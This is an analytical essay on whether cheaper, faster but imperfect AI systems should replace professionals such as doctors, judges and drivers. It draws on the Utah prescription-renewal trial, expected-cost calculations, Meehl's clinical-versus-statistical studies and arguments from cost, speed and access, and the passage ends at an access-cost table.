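# Should Imperfect AI Systems Replace Professionals When They Are Cheaper and Faster?

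## What is being decided, and what an AI system can be compared with

A clinic with a routine prescription to renew, or a law office with a routine lease to review, can give the case to a professional or, increasingly, to an AI system that costs a few dollars, finishes in minutes and is sometimes wrong. Professionals are sometimes wrong too, so the choice depends on how often each makes mistakes, what harm those mistakes do, what each costs, and what would otherwise have happened to the case. People who accept the same measurements can still disagree because they compare the AI system with different things. The thing it is compared with is usually called the comparator.

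Utah is testing this choice in medicine. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used an AI system to renew prescriptions there, under a trial agreement that sets aside certain state rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. Doctronic's data for January to September show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests.

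### Tasks, jobs and who approves the result

Renewing a prescription is one task within the job of family medicine, which includes many others that a renewal system doesn't do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives the aim of the trial as automating "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals", which covers only that task. Researchers usually study automation task by task. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), for example, breaks American occupations into 19,265 task statements and scores each from 0 to 100, where 100 means that a current language model can do the task from start to finish at a professional standard.

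A high score does not mean that an employer will hand the task to an AI system, let alone that anyone will lose a job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats exposure to AI, adoption of it, reassignment of a task and change in employment as separate stages, each of which may not lead to the next. Radiology is the standard cautionary example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon do their work. Nearly ten years later, radiologists were still overburdened and Hinton had withdrawn the prediction. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the mistake was to treat image analysis as the whole profession.

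People also disagree about what a task includes. A prescription renewal can be seen narrowly as checking a request against a guideline. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in a letter asking the state to suspend the trial, described it as an occasion for a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. If clinicians do all this at renewals, an AI system could check every request correctly and still do less than they did.

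It also matters who approves the result. An AI system is autonomous if its decisions take effect without a person approving each case. With a human in the loop, a person reviews or approves the output first. The Utah trial is designed to move from human approval to autonomy. In each group of medicines, physicians review the first 250 requests before they go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 after they are sent. The system then works alone and refers cases to a clinician when its rules require it. (*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes the later checking as a random sample of about 10%.) Later review may reveal a pattern of errors, but the patient already has the pills by then, so a system reviewed this way already counts as autonomous.

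*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that human doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic order. The $4 then bought both the software's answer and a physician's check, so it was a poor guide to what either would cost alone.

### Five comparators

The simplest standard for an AI system is perfection, meaning that it makes no errors. No profession meets that standard. Joshua Liu, a physician who runs a health-software company, argued in 2024 that it makes no sense to require an error rate of zero from AI when human clinicians do not have one. Zero errors is still the standard for particular kinds of error. New York's courts have a model rule, which individual judges may adopt, for documents prepared with AI. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that the person filing must review the document carefully and ensure that it contains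 no invented cases or statutes.

A human baseline is the measured performance of professionals on the same task as the AI system, under stated conditions. Researchers who want a demanding but attainable standard use the best professional's performance. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret research experiments, at least two experts attempt every task after 4 to 16 hours of paid preparation, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. This baseline depends on how many experts take part, because the best of ten attempts will usually beat the best of two even if the experts are equally skilled. A system can therefore fall short of the baseline just because the researchers recruited more experts.

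Liu prefers to compare AI systems with the typical professional, and holds that before wide use a system should be at least as safe and effective as the average human clinician. This standard is imprecise until someone chooses which clinicians to average. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues more generally that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the test and on the people sampled, and proposes placing each system within the whole distribution of human performance. A system that outperforms 55% of doctors is better than the typical doctor, but worse than the doctors that some patients already have.

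Many professionals now have AI tools, so a professional using AI is a separate comparison from one working without it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI systems build other AI agents, compared its system with two people per task, who each had a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. The system did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, but neither the system nor the people were consistently ahead. Which result is relevant to an employer depends on whether it could have hired the stronger person. A better AI model can improve the work of both the unaided system and the professional who uses it, so the standard set by professionals using AI can also rise.

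The last comparator is the service people actually get, which may be hurried, late or absent. In Utah, 22.1% of adults have no primary-care provider. The state relied heavily on this comparison when it considered whether Doctronic's AI must see a patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, that pharmacists in most states may issue some refills from the dispensing history alone, and that telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. Requiring the full record would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary channels do not meet.

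The same officials conceded that the comparison fails in some respects. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor examines them, but software that exchanges text with a patient does neither. A patient's history over time also matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial is aimed at. The officials decided to encourage access to the patient's record but not require it.

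The licensing board compared the system with a physician who reassesses the patient at each refill, while the policy office compared it with a covering clinician working through a queue. Neither had good measurements of how often each kind of renewal occurs. The office acknowledged that national data on the depth of review are limited, and the board cited none in its letter. Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement with human doctors does not help much either. An agreement rate counts the doctor as correct whenever the two differ, so it cannot show that the system is better, and it does not measure how careful the doctors were.

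The same system can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested a general-purpose Google model on 50 scans chosen for their difficulty. The model scored 51%, compared with 45% for radiologists in training and 83% for board-certified radiologists. These scores don't show how often radiologists misread ordinary scans. The result favors the model at a hospital where a trainee reads the night scans, but not at one with a certified radiologist on duty.

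The scoring rule, like the choice of people, can change the result of the comparison. A later version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, deducted points for confident wrong answers but not for "I don't know". The best model nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. The Decoder reported that with the penalty, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758.

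*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with doing nothing and with physicians working with and without AI. The study used 100 cases built from written questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Panels of physicians, mostly specialists, rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for individual AI models. In a randomized part of the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the same cases. Those with AI assistance outscored those without it, and many AI systems working alone outscored the assisted physicians.

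That is a strong result against generalists. But generalists had thought these questions worth sending to a specialist, and specialists helped write the marking scheme but did not take the test. The study therefore does not compare the AI system with specialists, which is the most important comparison for patients who can get a specialist's answer in reasonable time.

### What counts as an error

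The error rate, which is the share of all cases that come out wrong, can mislead badly on its own. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have cancer. A program that clears everybody is useless because it misses all ten cancers, yet its error rate is only 1%. Another program finds nine of the ten cancers but wrongly recalls 99 of the 990 healthy people. Nearly anyone would prefer the second program, even though its error rate is 10%.

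Two further measures, sensitivity and specificity, show the difference between the programs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases, such as cancers, that a test or reader finds. Specificity is the share of healthy or negative cases that it correctly clears. The program that clears everybody has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, while the other has 90% for both. Changing how much suspicion is enough to raise an alarm usually increases one measure and reduces the other.

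AI systems and professionals may strike different balances between harmful advice and needless escalation. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) measures these errors separately, comparing language models with physicians on deciding whether a patient can manage at home, needs a visit or needs further resources such as tests. Most of the models escalated needlessly more often than the physicians did. A clinic that counted only missed emergencies would not detect this difference, although it would notice the extra appointments.

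Severity is how much harm an error does. Wu and colleagues graded it action by action, with three physicians scoring every option on a nine-point scale. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it so. More than 80% of the severe errors in the AI output were omissions, where the system left out something the patient needed. Williams explains why omissions are hard to catch in legal work. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation and discover that the case does not exist, but has to do the research again to find a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. Williams therefore treats the chance of catching a failure before it does harm as a third quantity, alongside frequency and severity, and finds that existing studies of legal AI barely measure it.

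### The expected cost of a case

The measures come together in the expected cost per case, the average cost of handling a case by a given method once its errors are included:

$$C = p + \sum_i q_i L_i + d + v$$

Here *p* is the price, *q* the probability of each kind of error, *L* the loss that kind of error causes, *d* the cost of delay and *v* the cost of checking. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses a formula of nearly this form to choose between AI models. Banerjee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people and machines, so that a firm that wants the lowest cost gives a task to the AI system whenever the system's risk-adjusted cost is lower than a person's.

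In a hypothetical case, a professional charges $200 and errs in 5% of cases, while an AI system charges $5 and errs in 8%. Without delay or checking costs, if every error costs $2,000, the formula gives a total of $300 for the professional ($200 plus 5% of $2,000) and $165 for the AI system ($5 plus 8% of $2,000). If every error costs $10,000, the totals are $700 and $805, so the professional is cheaper.

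The two break even when an error causes a loss of $6,500, which is the $195 difference in price divided by the 0.03 difference in error rate. If someone has to monitor the AI at $60 per case, the price advantage shrinks to $135 and the break-even loss falls to $4,500.

| Loss per error | Professional | AI system | AI system with $60 monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $300 | $165 | $225 |
| $4,500 | $425 | $365 | $425 |
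| $6,500 | $525 | $525 | $585 |
| $10,000 | $700 | $805 | $865 |

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does the same calculation in working time. Suppose an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three undetected defects per hundred tasks. It saves 1,800 minutes over a hundred tasks, so it is worth using only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix. A break-even figure is useful because nobody has to agree on the loss in advance, so a clinic renewing an antihistamine and one renewing a blood thinner can read the same table and choose differently.

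However, this answer is sensitive to its inputs. If the AI system's true error rate is 9% rather than 8%, the break-even loss drops from $6,500 to $4,875, and if it is 7%, the break-even loss rises to $9,750. A trial on 100 cases cannot reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from 8%, let alone 8% from 9%. The answer depends just as much on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Liu notes that AI note-taking software may be more prone to making up a detail and a human more prone to forgetting one, and there is no reason why those errors should do equal damage. If the professional's errors cost $2,000 on average and the AI system's cost $4,000, the professional becomes the cheaper choice, with a total of $300 compared with $325 for the AI system.

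Checking AI output takes time, but it also changes the error rate. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI draft for a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it through, accepts it and finishes in six minutes, with both wrong figures still in place. An estimate that combined the second analyst's time with the first analyst's accuracy would be wrong for both. Doctronic's figures need similar care because the cost of a renewal service has to include whatever happens to the requests that its AI does not complete.

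The formula also adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. Zellinger and Thomson's estimate for a wrong diagnosis shows how much this can matter. They take an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and assume that two-thirds of claims follow a genuine error, that a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. On those numbers, about one error in 1,500 leads to a claim, and the expected cost of an error is $333, although they also give the figure as roughly $1,000. With $333 in the invented example, the AI system is far less expensive, at about $32 against $217. But $333 is the cost to whoever pays malpractice claims. A patient with a missed tumour loses far more and, on the same assumptions, will almost never bring a claim. A clinic that enters its own liability as *L* and a patient who enters the harm can therefore both calculate correctly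 and reach opposite decisions.

An average also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Eighty mistakes in 1,000 cases give the same average whether they occur at random or all affect patients with the same rare condition. Nor does the average show whether anyone has to explain a wrong decision, put it right or lose a licence over it. Banerjee and colleagues leave the division of accountability between people and AI out of their model.

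## The view that doing better than the professional is enough

On the most direct comparative view, an AI system should take over a task once it does the task better than the people who do it now. The mistakes it still makes are a reason to improve it, but they don't justify going back to people who make more. Psychologists were already having this argument in the 1950s, when the alternative to the professional was a formula that a clerk could work out by hand.

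### Formulas and clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making a forecast from the facts of a case. In clinical prediction a professional judges the facts, while in statistical or "mechanical" prediction a fixed rule combines them. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did at least as well as the professionals in every one of them, once a statistical mistake in one study is corrected.

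The rules could be very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, such as their age and the nature of their crime, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

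A far larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, came to a similar result. It combined studies of human health and behavior and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's account of the same research, 64 of 136 studies favored the mechanical method, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favored the professional. A study counted as favoring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the professionals had more information than the formula did. The eight studies that favored the professional had nothing obvious in common, so they did not reveal a field in which professionals are reliably more accurate.

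Grove and Meehl count the ties in favor of the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding a case by staff conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

The professionals' most interesting objection is that a formula can miss rare facts that a person would notice. Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. If the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, anyone who knows this should ignore the equation. Clinicians often say that they overrule a formula because they have noticed a fact like this.

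Grove and Meehl reply that when the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts. If the clinician is right in 80 of those, the formula is right in the other 120 and makes 40 more correct forecasts overall. Clinicians are seldom more accurate than the formula in the studies, so they cannot usually be right in most of their disagreements with it. They might still improve on the formula by overriding it in only a few cases, based on facts as plain as a plaster cast. Grove and Meehl thought this worth studying and knew of nobody who had done so.

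These results concern one step in professional work, combining facts that somebody, sometimes a professional, has already gathered. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, the scale that outperformed the psychiatrists included ratings of the patients' character that only a psychiatrist could have supplied. A modern AI system may also have to interview the patient, and unlike a formula it can give different answers to the same facts. Meehl's research undermines the presumption that trained judgment must be better, but each AI system still has to be tested against professionals and shown to do better.

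The comparison also has to use the same cases for the AI and the professional. Grove and Meehl excluded some studies in which the formula had to make a prediction for everybody but clinicians could decline to, because the clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases. Professionals now need the same precaution, because an AI may complete only the easier cases. Doctronic's AI completed only about a quarter of the refill requests it received in Utah. If the others were harder, it would be unfair to compare its accuracy on the completed requests with that of a doctor who handles all of them.

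### Comparing real alternatives

The economist Harold Demsetz thought that economists often failed to compare real institutions with each other. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticized what he called the nirvana approach, in which people conclude that a real institution is inefficient because it falls short of an ideal one. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces, he says the ideal is still useful as a yardstick for measuring all the practical options.

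Demsetz listed three fallacies that people who take the nirvana approach are prone to: assuming that the grass is greener elsewhere, that lunch can be free, and that people could be different. The last is easy to commit in arguments about AI. For example, a rule that a doctor must check every AI answer looks safe if we imagine that the doctor will check the two-hundredth answer of the day as carefully as the first.

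Enthusiasts for AI can make the same mistakes. They may compare today's overworked doctors with the AI systems expected in 2030, or a doctor's record in a crowded clinic with a program's score on written cases. Both comparisons also set a real institution beside an ideal one. Demsetz's argument supports replacing the professional only if we judge the AI system by how it would work in the same clinic, including its failures and running costs.

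### Volokh's test

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a procedure for making this comparison. He imagines software that can write legal arguments as well as a lawyer does, and asks whether courts should eventually let it decide cases.

Volokh first sets aside how the software works. He considers a program that diagnoses disease reliably enough a good diagnostician, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Likewise, he does not think it matters whether a program "understands" the precedents if its legal opinions are sound.

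He then compares its results with people's, in what he calls the modified John Henry test. In the American folk story, the railroad worker John Henry races a steam drill and wins. Volokh points out that the victory did not matter to the railroad, which could not hire a team of John Henrys. The drill only had to beat the workers the railroad could get.

The test gives the same tasks, perhaps ten of them, to the program and to about ten average performers. If the results can't be measured objectively, a panel of experts scores them without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. Volokh adds that its mistakes should be no more frequent or more serious than the human ones. For example, an interpreter who turns "I didn't do it" into "I did it" does more damage than one who chooses a clumsy word.

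The AI has to be compared with the average member of what Volokh calls the "relevant pool". A company that hires first-rate translators for a billion-dollar deal should compare translation software with them. An AI candidate for the Supreme Court should have to match experienced appellate judges, the people presidents usually consider for the job.

Volokh would measure the quality of legal argument by its persuasiveness. Retired judges would read the competing opinions and report which ones convinced them. For questions of fact, such as whether a witness is lying, he would use a different test, in which the program and the human judges watch recorded testimony from cases where the organizers already know the truth.

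A program that keeps passing could be promoted the way a law firm promotes an associate to partner, when the firm judges the associate's work good enough overall and stops reviewing each brief. Before dropping human review, Volokh would run the test again, comparing the program's unedited work with work edited by a human. If the panel finds no difference, the editor may not be worth paying for. He would let businesses try AI arbitration by consent long before any court imposed an AI judge, and he thinks most AI judges would need a constitutional amendment. There is a separate dispute over whether people want more from a judge than a convincing opinion.

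The blinded panel is the best part of this design, because experts who know that a machine wrote something may rate it higher or lower for that reason. But ten tasks would be far too few. A program that errs in a quarter of all cases has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a mistake. Judging opinions by how persuasive they are is also a weak way to catch omissions, whether a program or a judge wrote them, because the panel would have to repeat the research to notice what was missing.

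The idea of promotion now appears in medical regulation. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports that in August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued a discussion paper on whether to assess devices with generative AI in a similar way to physicians.

### The case for AI doctors

In the same month, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. Emanuel is a physician and bioethicist who advised the White House on health policy. In the essay, they argue that AI working alone will probably provide better care than physicians in the thinking parts of medicine, whether or not the physicians use AI.

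Emanuel and his co-authors hold that AI already equals or outperforms licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap will probably widen, because AI is improving while reliance on it may weaken doctors' skills. They also argue that when a system is better than the doctors using it, their corrections will tend to make its decisions worse. They would leave surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures to people.

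They forecast that superior autonomous AI will "likely be ready" for real medical use "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", but they do not expect it to be free of errors. Emanuel told Southwick, in the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), that AI systems would inevitably make mistakes, "just like doctors", and that nobody should think they are foolproof.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to look closely at which studies they relied on, though it does not make their argument wrong. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that nearly all the data came from written cases and simulated tasks. The four authors also discounted a review of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage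 for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but newer models have also replaced many of those in the studies they cite with approval.

Whether good performance on these tasks makes patients healthier is a harder question. Ranji raises it in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* by recalling that researchers who measure the quality of health care have long distinguished the resources a clinic has, what its staff do and what happens to its patients. Most of the evidence in the essay concerns what the AI does. A correct diagnosis helps only if the patient gets the treatment, and simulations leave out patients who fail to collect their prescriptions. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay acknowledges its reliance on simulations and blames rules on liability, regulation and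 payment for limiting trials in real clinics.

Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, puts more weight on the failings of present care. She attributes more than 250,000 American deaths a year to medical error in *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, a summary of her book *Dr. Bot*. Other researchers dispute totals of this size, which depend on extrapolating from small samples and on deciding which deaths better care would have prevented. Blease accepts that AI systems make errors and can be biased, but asks "who or what makes fewer mistakes?" She expects bias to be easier to remove from software than from decisions that doctors make under pressure.

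According to a hostile review in the New Statesman (2025), Blease concludes that AI should replace doctors, at least in primary care. Her figure of 250,000 deaths from errors, even if correct, cannot establish this by itself, because the number of deaths an AI system would prevent depends on how many of those errors it would avoid and how many new ones it would introduce.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, starts from much the same complaint about medical error. His book *A Giant Leap*, as quoted in Publishers Weekly, states the comparative view briefly: "AI doesn't have to be perfect to be better." Yet he expects the best care to come from doctors who use AI. One can therefore reject perfection as the standard without concluding that AI should replace the professional.

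### The cost of waiting

If a new system is already better than the old one, every year of delay causes avoidable harm. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND (2017) estimated that harm for self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They made the comparison under hundreds of combinations of assumptions, including how fast the cars improve and how quickly people adopt them. The early launch saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

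A simplified example shows where such a large number comes from. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and self-driving cars do a quarter of the driving, which would otherwise have caused 10,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer save 1,000 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer save 9,000. If the better cars are 15 years away, launching the first ones now saves 15,000 people in the meantime. Adoption also takes time, so with an early launch, more people already have a self-driving car when the better software arrives.

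In the same example, the early launch would do more harm than good if early crashes turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars by two years. Each year of delay would mean 8,000 more deaths, the difference between the two kinds of car, for a total of 16,000. The argument for starting early therefore depends on early use speeding up improvement, or at least not slowing it much. Emanuel thinks people are "a little more forgiving" of a death caused by a person than of one caused by a machine, which makes a backlash a real possibility in medicine too.

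Evidence on self-driving cars now comes from real driving as well as models. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is much more than the 10% improvement in the RAND model's early launch, although the RAND estimates concern deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo covered, which is too few to measure an improvement in deaths with any precision.

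California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but a week later it was still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets.

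California's decision is compatible with the comparative view if one applies it to each kind of driving separately. The state removed the cars from the roads where the problem had occurred and left them where their record was good. A supporter of the view could object that California restricted cars that are safer than human drivers over an incident that hurt nobody. But freeway construction zones make up a tiny part of the 270 million miles driven, so the average reveals little about them. A car can be much safer than people overall and still be worse in one situation that people handle easily.

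### Which human driver, and which professional?

British law uses a different human benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

A careful driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose that 90% of driving is careful and causes one injury crash per million miles, while the other 10% is dangerous and causes 11. The average is two. A self-driving car that causes 1.5 is 25% better than the average driver and 50% worse than the careful one. Injuries fall if the car replaces a random selection of driving, but rise if only careful drivers buy it.

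One reply, based on Volokh's relevant pool, is to compare the car with whoever would otherwise have been driving. By that test, the average driver is too low a standard for a car that replaces sober taxi drivers, and the careful driver is too high a standard for a car that takes home drunk people who would otherwise have driven. By the same reasoning, an AI that reads a hospital's night scans should be compared with a trainee if a trainee would otherwise read them.

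The reply works when the people making the decision know whom the system will replace. A regulator approving a car or a medical program for general sale usually doesn't, and the higher standard protects people who would have had a careful driver or a good doctor. But in the example, that standard would also keep a car off the road that could have reduced injuries. The choice of standard matters less as systems improve. In the example, a car with 82% fewer crashes than the average driver would have 0.36 per million miles, also well below the careful driver's rate.

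### Outcomes that nobody observes

Comparing mistakes also requires knowing what they were, and professionals' own decisions can make this impossible. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. When a doctor sends a patient home without a biopsy, a small cancer may go undetected for years. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the outcome, or label, is known only for the cases that a person has selected.

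The problem appeared in the earliest research on mechanical prediction. Burgess's 3,000 cases were all parolees, so he had no outcomes for prisoners who never got parole. His count might have worked better or worse on them.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied the problem using bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They could not directly compare its choices with the judges', because it would have released some people whom the judges had jailed, and no one knows whether those people would have appeared. Estimating this from released defendants with similar records is risky, because the judge may have seen something in the courtroom, such as a supportive family or a threatening manner, that is not in the records.

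The researchers solved this by comparing lenient and strict judges who see similar defendants. Imagine that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the algorithm jail the ten it rates most dangerous. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. No outcomes are missing, because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released.

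The algorithm selected better than the judges did. In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could reduce crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These larger estimates require assumptions about how jailed defendants would behave if released, because the algorithm would release some of them. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how wrong these assumptions would have to be before the advantage disappeared.

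The algorithm could also outperform judges because it is designed for a narrower aim. A judge may release a parent who is somewhat likely to miss a court date because jail would leave the children without care. In the data, that release looks like a bad prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the algorithm did worse on other goals, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities. They found that it could improve on the judges on those goals too, but they could not check goals that the court records do not contain.

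Missing data on outcomes also weaken the professional's claim. A judge never learns which jailed defendants would have returned to court, and so has little chance to correct a habit of jailing the wrong people. Emanuel conceded to Southwick that the rate at which doctors misdiagnose patients is uncertain: "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high." He wants studies in real clinics partly to find out. A trial that randomly assigned patients to a doctor or an AI system, and followed all of them whatever the first decision was, would measure both sides' mistakes in the same way.

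## The view that a less accurate system can be justified by cost, speed and access

Some philosophers and officials argue that an AI system doesn't have to outperform the professionals it would replace. Even if a fair trial found that it makes somewhat more mistakes than doctors, they think it may still be the right choice, because it frees money for other patients, gives an answer sooner or reaches people who would otherwise get no help.

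### Saving money

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) defend this position in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*. They define accuracy as the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, and compare the AI system with the best clinician who was reasonably available, often the one it replaced. They focus on cases that are difficult for their position, in which AI systems decide alone about deadly diseases. If a lower standard can be right there, it should be easier to defend for minor complaints.

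Supporters of this view point first to cost. Health services have limited budgets, so money they spend diagnosing one patient is not available to treat another. If switching to a cheaper, slightly less accurate system frees enough money to do more good elsewhere than the lost accuracy does harm, patients as a whole benefit.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the professional charged $200 per case and erred in 5% of cases, while the AI system cost $5 per case and erred in 8%. Over 1,000 cases, switching to the AI saves $195,000 and adds 30 errors, a saving of $6,500 for each extra error. A hospital that can prevent an equally serious harm elsewhere for less than $6,500 does more good by switching, provided it spends the savings that way. Mainz and colleagues accept this condition. A public health service with a fixed budget might meet it, but a private clinic that keeps the savings as profit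 does not, and its patients get worse diagnoses.

It also matters which patients gain. Mainz and colleagues imagine a cheaper, less accurate test for stomach cancer, with the savings spent on better treatment for broken ankles. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's benefits, would approve if enough ankles healed better. Many other philosophers would say that no number of slightly better ankles makes up for a missed cancer. Mainz and colleagues don't take sides, but point out that their argument works on either view when savings on less serious conditions are spent on more serious ones. On the second view, the cost argument is weakest for deadly diseases, which are the cases they set out to defend.

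Their main example of savings, a study of screening for diabetic eye disease in Singapore, involves no loss of accuracy. Xie and colleagues (2020) projected savings of about $15 million a year by 2050. They found that screening cost least when software screened every patient and people rechecked the ones it flagged. This cost $62 per patient per year, compared with $66 for software alone and $77 for people alone. Software alone cost more than the combination because its false alarms sent more healthy people to specialists. The cost of errors can therefore cancel out the savings from cheaper readings.

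### Deciding sooner

The second reason is speed. Mainz and colleagues argue that a faster decision can be better than a more accurate one when delay is very harmful and unnecessary treatment is acceptable compared with late treatment or none. They think sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, meets both conditions. It kills roughly 30% of patients, and each hour without treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. A system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before doctors would see the signs.

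In their hypothetical example, doctors and an AI system each assess 100 patients. The doctors make ten mistakes, half of them missed cases and half false alarms. The AI makes twice as many of each. All five patients whom the doctors miss die, and so do ten whose sepsis they find too late. With the AI, only the ten missed patients die, because the others get treatment in time. The less accurate method therefore loses ten patients and the more accurate one loses 15. (The paper also describes all 100 patients as having sepsis, which would make false alarms impossible, but the death counts don't depend on this.)

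The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions favor the AI. Some people die of sepsis even with prompt treatment, and five such deaths among the AI's patients would erase its advantage. Mainz and colleagues also describe antibiotics and intravenous fluids as having no significant side effects, but fluids can be dangerous for a patient with heart failure and antibiotics can cause severe allergic reactions.

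Real systems may also miss far more cases. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a sepsis alarm already used at hundreds of American hospitals. The alarm missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Newer systems may do much better, but a five-hour head start helps only the patients the system flags.

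More importantly, the hospital can use both the AI and doctors. If doctors keep examining patients after the AI makes its prediction, they can find some of the ten people it missed. An early alarm followed by a doctor's examination should save more lives than either alone, so the example is a better argument for adding the AI than for removing the doctors.

### When the alternative is no help

The argument from access leads to a similar conclusion. At the earlier prices and error rates, if every error costs $10,000, the expected cost per case is $700 with a professional and $805 with the AI system, so the professional is better for anyone who can get one. Now suppose that 1,000 people need help, only 400 can pay for a professional, and each person who gets no help loses $1,000.

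| Arrangement | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals for 400, no help for 600 | 400 × $700 + 600 × $1,000 | $880,000 |
| AI for everyone | 1,000 × $805 | $805,000 |
| Professionals for 400, AI for 600 | 400 × $700 + 600 × $805 | $763,000 |
| Professionals for everyone | 1,000 × $700 | $700,000 |

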